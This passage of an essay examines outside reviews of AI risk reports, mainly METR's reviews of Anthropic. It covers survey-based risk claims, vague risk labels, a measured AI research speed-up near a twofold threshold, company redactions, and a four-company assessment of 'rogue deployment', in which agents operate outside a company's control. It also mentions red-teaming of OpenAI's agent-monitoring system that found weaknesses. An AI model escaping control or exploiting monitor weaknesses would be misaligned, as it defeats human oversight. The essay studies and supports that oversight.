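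The result wasn't unanimous at first either, as five of the 16 gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but pointed out that people may feel pushed towards a reassuring answer when their employer follows up only on the worrying ones. One of the five never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted that person as a no.

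The survey's wording also revealed its purpose. Its title referred to the safety level that Anthropic wanted to rule in or out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR doubted that staff could answer accurately in any case, because programmers in its own trials had badly misjudged how AI affected their work.

The largest gap in the logic, which better survey results would not have closed, is that progress could become dangerously fast without full automation. AI could write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of the research.

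METR rated the main claims as follows.

| Claim, shortened | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating R&D in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe by this route is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
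| The same would hold if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |

These ratings come from an updated review, which METR wrote assuming that Anthropic would correct the miscounted answer. In the original review, METR treated the miscount as a significant issue with the information. METR recommends reading the original because it covers the report as Anthropic first wrote it.

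In the second and third rows, METR wasn't sure that Anthropic's argument justified calling the risk low, but agreed that the risk was very low because it had other evidence. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. METR wrote that it would "likely disagree" with the conclusion if it had only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

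METR in effect ruled both that the risk was very low and that Anthropic hadn't shown this. Which ruling matters depends on the decision. Someone wondering in May 2026 whether to worry about Opus 4.6 needed the ruling on the risk. But in a safety case the developer has the burden of proof, so an assessor applying that rule would have had to fail Anthropic, even while believing the model was safe in this respect.

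The verdict on the evidence also matters more for the next model. An assessor can learn little about a more capable successor from months of uneventful use of Opus 4.6, and METR noted that neither the report nor its review applied to Claude Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had relied on the same survey for a new model before release, assessors would have had far less outside evidence to make up for the survey's flaws.

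In May, METR found no critical issues in Anthropic's report, but it defines a critical issue as one that makes it disagree with the report's conclusion. Outside evidence had already persuaded METR that the conclusion was right, so hardly any flaw in Anthropic's argument could have counted as critical. METR said that without that evidence, it would probably have asked for much more information and graded some issues as critical if the answers were not good enough. A reader who sees only "no critical issues" could easily think that the argument was sound. An assessor can avoid this confusion by grading the argument on the company's evidence alone and reporting separately whether the conclusion seems true.

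### How low is "very low"?

Anthropic and METR agreed on the phrase "very low" without attaching a probability, number of deaths or time period to it. One reader might take it to mean a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people, and another a 1 in a million chance. Only the second is within the virology model's limit of 1 in 100,000.

The labels are also inconsistent. In October 2025 METR called the same sabotage risk "low" in its opening summary and "very low" later in the document. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that its evidence about automated research was enough to consider the risk "low for the time being", while METR gave the report's overall conclusion as "very low". Either "low" and "very low" are different levels and at least one of these statements is wrong, or they are the same level and a change from one to the other doesn't indicate a change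 in risk.

Anthropic made that change in its next report, which covered February to July 2026. It raised its rating of the risk that misaligned models pose in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Without figures, an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic thought the risk had risen by half or a hundredfold.

ai.rud.is also reports that Anthropic revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons for the worse, after discovering that one of its classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous exchanges, had had a gap for eleven months. This is the closest real counterpart to the virology model, and METR had not reviewed the two sections on such weapons in the February report. An outside reviewer who examined only the logic of those sections might have missed the gap anyway. Finding it would have required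 checking that the filter was running on all the traffic it was meant to cover.

METR's three ratings cover whether Anthropic described a risk correctly and argued well for its conclusion, but not whether the public should have to bear that risk.

### Four companies at once

In May 2026 METR also published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. No company had written the claim under review. The report assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which agents operate inside a company but outside its control. METR examined whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm.

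The four companies let METR test internal models, read the models' chains of thought and review non-public evidence, according to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's repost of METR's announcement. Each company received a private report and could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public one. METR stated that the public report left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report said otherwise.

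Asking four companies the same questions about the same month (16 February to 16 March) makes their answers easier to compare than documents each company writes about itself. The findings cover only that month, so a company that began using a stronger model in April would need a new assessment.

One complaint about the report was that it gave no probabilities. An assessor with a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year therefore can't use it to judge whether any of the four companies meets that limit. METR could fairly answer that a precise figure would have been a guess, since experts gave such different estimates even for something as common as ransomware. But METR could have given a wide range, or said whether it thought the risk was above or below 1 in 1,000. Readers would then know roughly what it meant and could later check whether it was wrong.

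### October and November 2026: low risk and a possible early warning

METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in two parts, on very different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their October review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who see only the report can spot a bad inference, but they are unlikely to discover something the company left out, such as the missing survey answer. METR had learned about that omission from correspondence with Anthropic while preparing its previous review.

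The November review covered automated research, and METR had much more evidence to work with. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

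METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold Anthropic had set.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different things. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's July 2026 policy. A company observer would have to find both of the following:

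1. The abilities of Anthropic's models are improving, or will soon improve, twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research.
2. AI doing AI research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

This threshold measures the speed of progress. Faster progress would end in a catastrophe only if it produced a dangerous model before anyone had adequate safeguards for it, and someone then misused that model or lost control of it. An early-warning threshold is useful only if a company crosses it while those events are still unlikely. A company can therefore be over the threshold and still pose a low risk for now, but it has less time to prepare for the next models.

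In its public report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a true figure above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

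Nobody can measure this speed-up precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the review, shows how much the estimates differ. Bot Mutiny and Brinsa give the following figures, which compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
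|---|---|
| Anthropic's index of test scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| The judgement of most METR staff on the project | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise them) |

The threshold falls inside most of these ranges, so the verdict depends partly on how an assessor reads Anthropic's rule. The rule compares current progress with the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much. METR's comparison period may have been a slow one for Anthropic, which would make the later speed-up look larger than the rule intends. METR also guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. That is below the threshold if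 only the part caused by AI counts, but the full doubling reaches the threshold if AI only has to be a plausible explanation.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Several months earlier, METR had criticised Anthropic for assuming that research would be safe until AI could automate it fully. The acceleration METR then found came mostly from AI helping people, the possibility that Anthropic's February argument had left out.

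### What the companies let reviewers see and publish

The reviewer's contract affects how much a verdict is worth. METR's agreements with Anthropic have differed from one piece of work to the next.

| METR's work | Main evidence | Anthropic's power over the text | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 review | Risk report, an extra private document, answers to questions | Redaction and veto | Redacted nothing |
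| October 2026 review | Internal risk report only | Redaction and veto | Redacted nothing, though METR made minor changes after its feedback |
| November 2026 assessment | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Summaries of tests on Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 before release | Information from Anthropic and limited use of the models | Review and editing | METR approved the final text |

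A company's veto over publication can mislead the public even if the company never edits a review. Suppose a reviewer examines ten risk reports and rejects three, and the company blocks those three reviews. The public sees only seven favourable reviews, all of them honest. For the May review, Anthropic reduced this danger by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. Anthropic also let METR publish a finding that its evidence was inadequate. Nobody knows whether it would have done the same if METR had concluded the risk was high. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions, with no general veto.

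Redactions don't change a reviewer's verdict, but they make it harder for anyone else to check. In October 2025 Anthropic's redactions were small, and METR found them reasonable after assessing their scope, the reasons for them, the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any disagreement. By November 2026 Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where a finding depended on evidence it couldn't show.

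Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern if the danger is that AI research is moving too fast, because publishing information that speeds it up would add to the danger. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider can't tell which motive mattered more in any particular case. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

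One way around this is to show the evidence to someone else with a duty to the public. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Congress should ask for the full report and subpoena Anthropic if necessary. He believes METR was free to publish only part of its case and that the rest is stronger. He may be right, but the public would have to take that on trust too.

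Access like an employee's is better than access to a single document, but it has limits. METR's staff could ask researchers what the numbers meant, and they got more than they had expected. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the unreleased models to test for itself, according to Brinsa. The team was therefore well placed to notice careless mistakes and selective reporting, but less able to detect deliberately false data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it's uncertain how well the result applies to messier work.

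Evaluations before a release usually rest on less evidence. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it: scores on 212 tests, a completed questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It could also use the model for ten business days. Its evaluation of Mythos 5.2 was similar, and METR (2026) refers readers to the November assessment for a broader picture based on much more internal information. The most thorough verdicts have so far come late. METR's ruling on the models of 15 July did not appear until 5 November.

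METR says it took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR also says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need fees from the companies it reviews. But it needs their permission to review them, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms.

Companies also have a reason to be careful about which reviewers they admit, because each additional organisation that holds their secrets is another place attackers could steal them from. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive.

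There are few signs yet of another organisation doing this kind of work in public. In 2026, an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, joined a METR employee for three weeks to attack OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and they found several new weaknesses. They tested whether the safeguard worked but did not rule on whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Anthropic's staff have reviewed its risk reports, but they are not outsiders. Most of what is known about how such reviews work in practice therefore comes from one reviewer, and largely from its reviews of one company.

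### Publish the evidence first, or rule now?

More verdicts will come from the auditors that signatories of the White House accord on AI are to hire by 31 December 2026. The accord sets no date for finishing the audits, so a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract and then go a long time without a finding.

In September 2026 Cotra argued for a different order, in which companies publish their evidence before anyone verifies or certifies it. The May review shows why that could help. Anyone who can read the survey question and its possible answers can see, without special access, that "under 50%" can't establish a very low risk. Dozens of critics could find flaws like this within days, whereas METR's review took nine weeks from start to publication. A certificate issued too early might discourage critics from looking, much as confidence in the Nimrod's record discouraged people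 from reading its safety case. METR states that its assessments give no assurance of safety, but a busy politician or customer may still treat a favourable review as one.

Publication would not have exposed everything, though. METR learned about the missing survey answer from private correspondence. In November it could tell the public that Anthropic's private estimate was closer to the threshold than the published wording suggested, which people would not have known if METR had waited for Anthropic to publish the underlying data. Companies also keep releasing models while reviewers wait. If a reviewer refuses to rule until all the evidence is public, the company has only its own verdict when it decides whether to release a model.

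Cotra's order makes most sense for evidence that a company can publish with little harm, such as survey questions, test methods and how it counted the results. An assessor can ask for all of this to be public before giving a verdict. For evidence that would help rivals or attackers, a private review is probably the best outsiders can get, and the reviewer should state how far the verdict depends on it. One reviewer may still not be enough, because a second team with the same access might reach a different conclusion. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence from November had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together.
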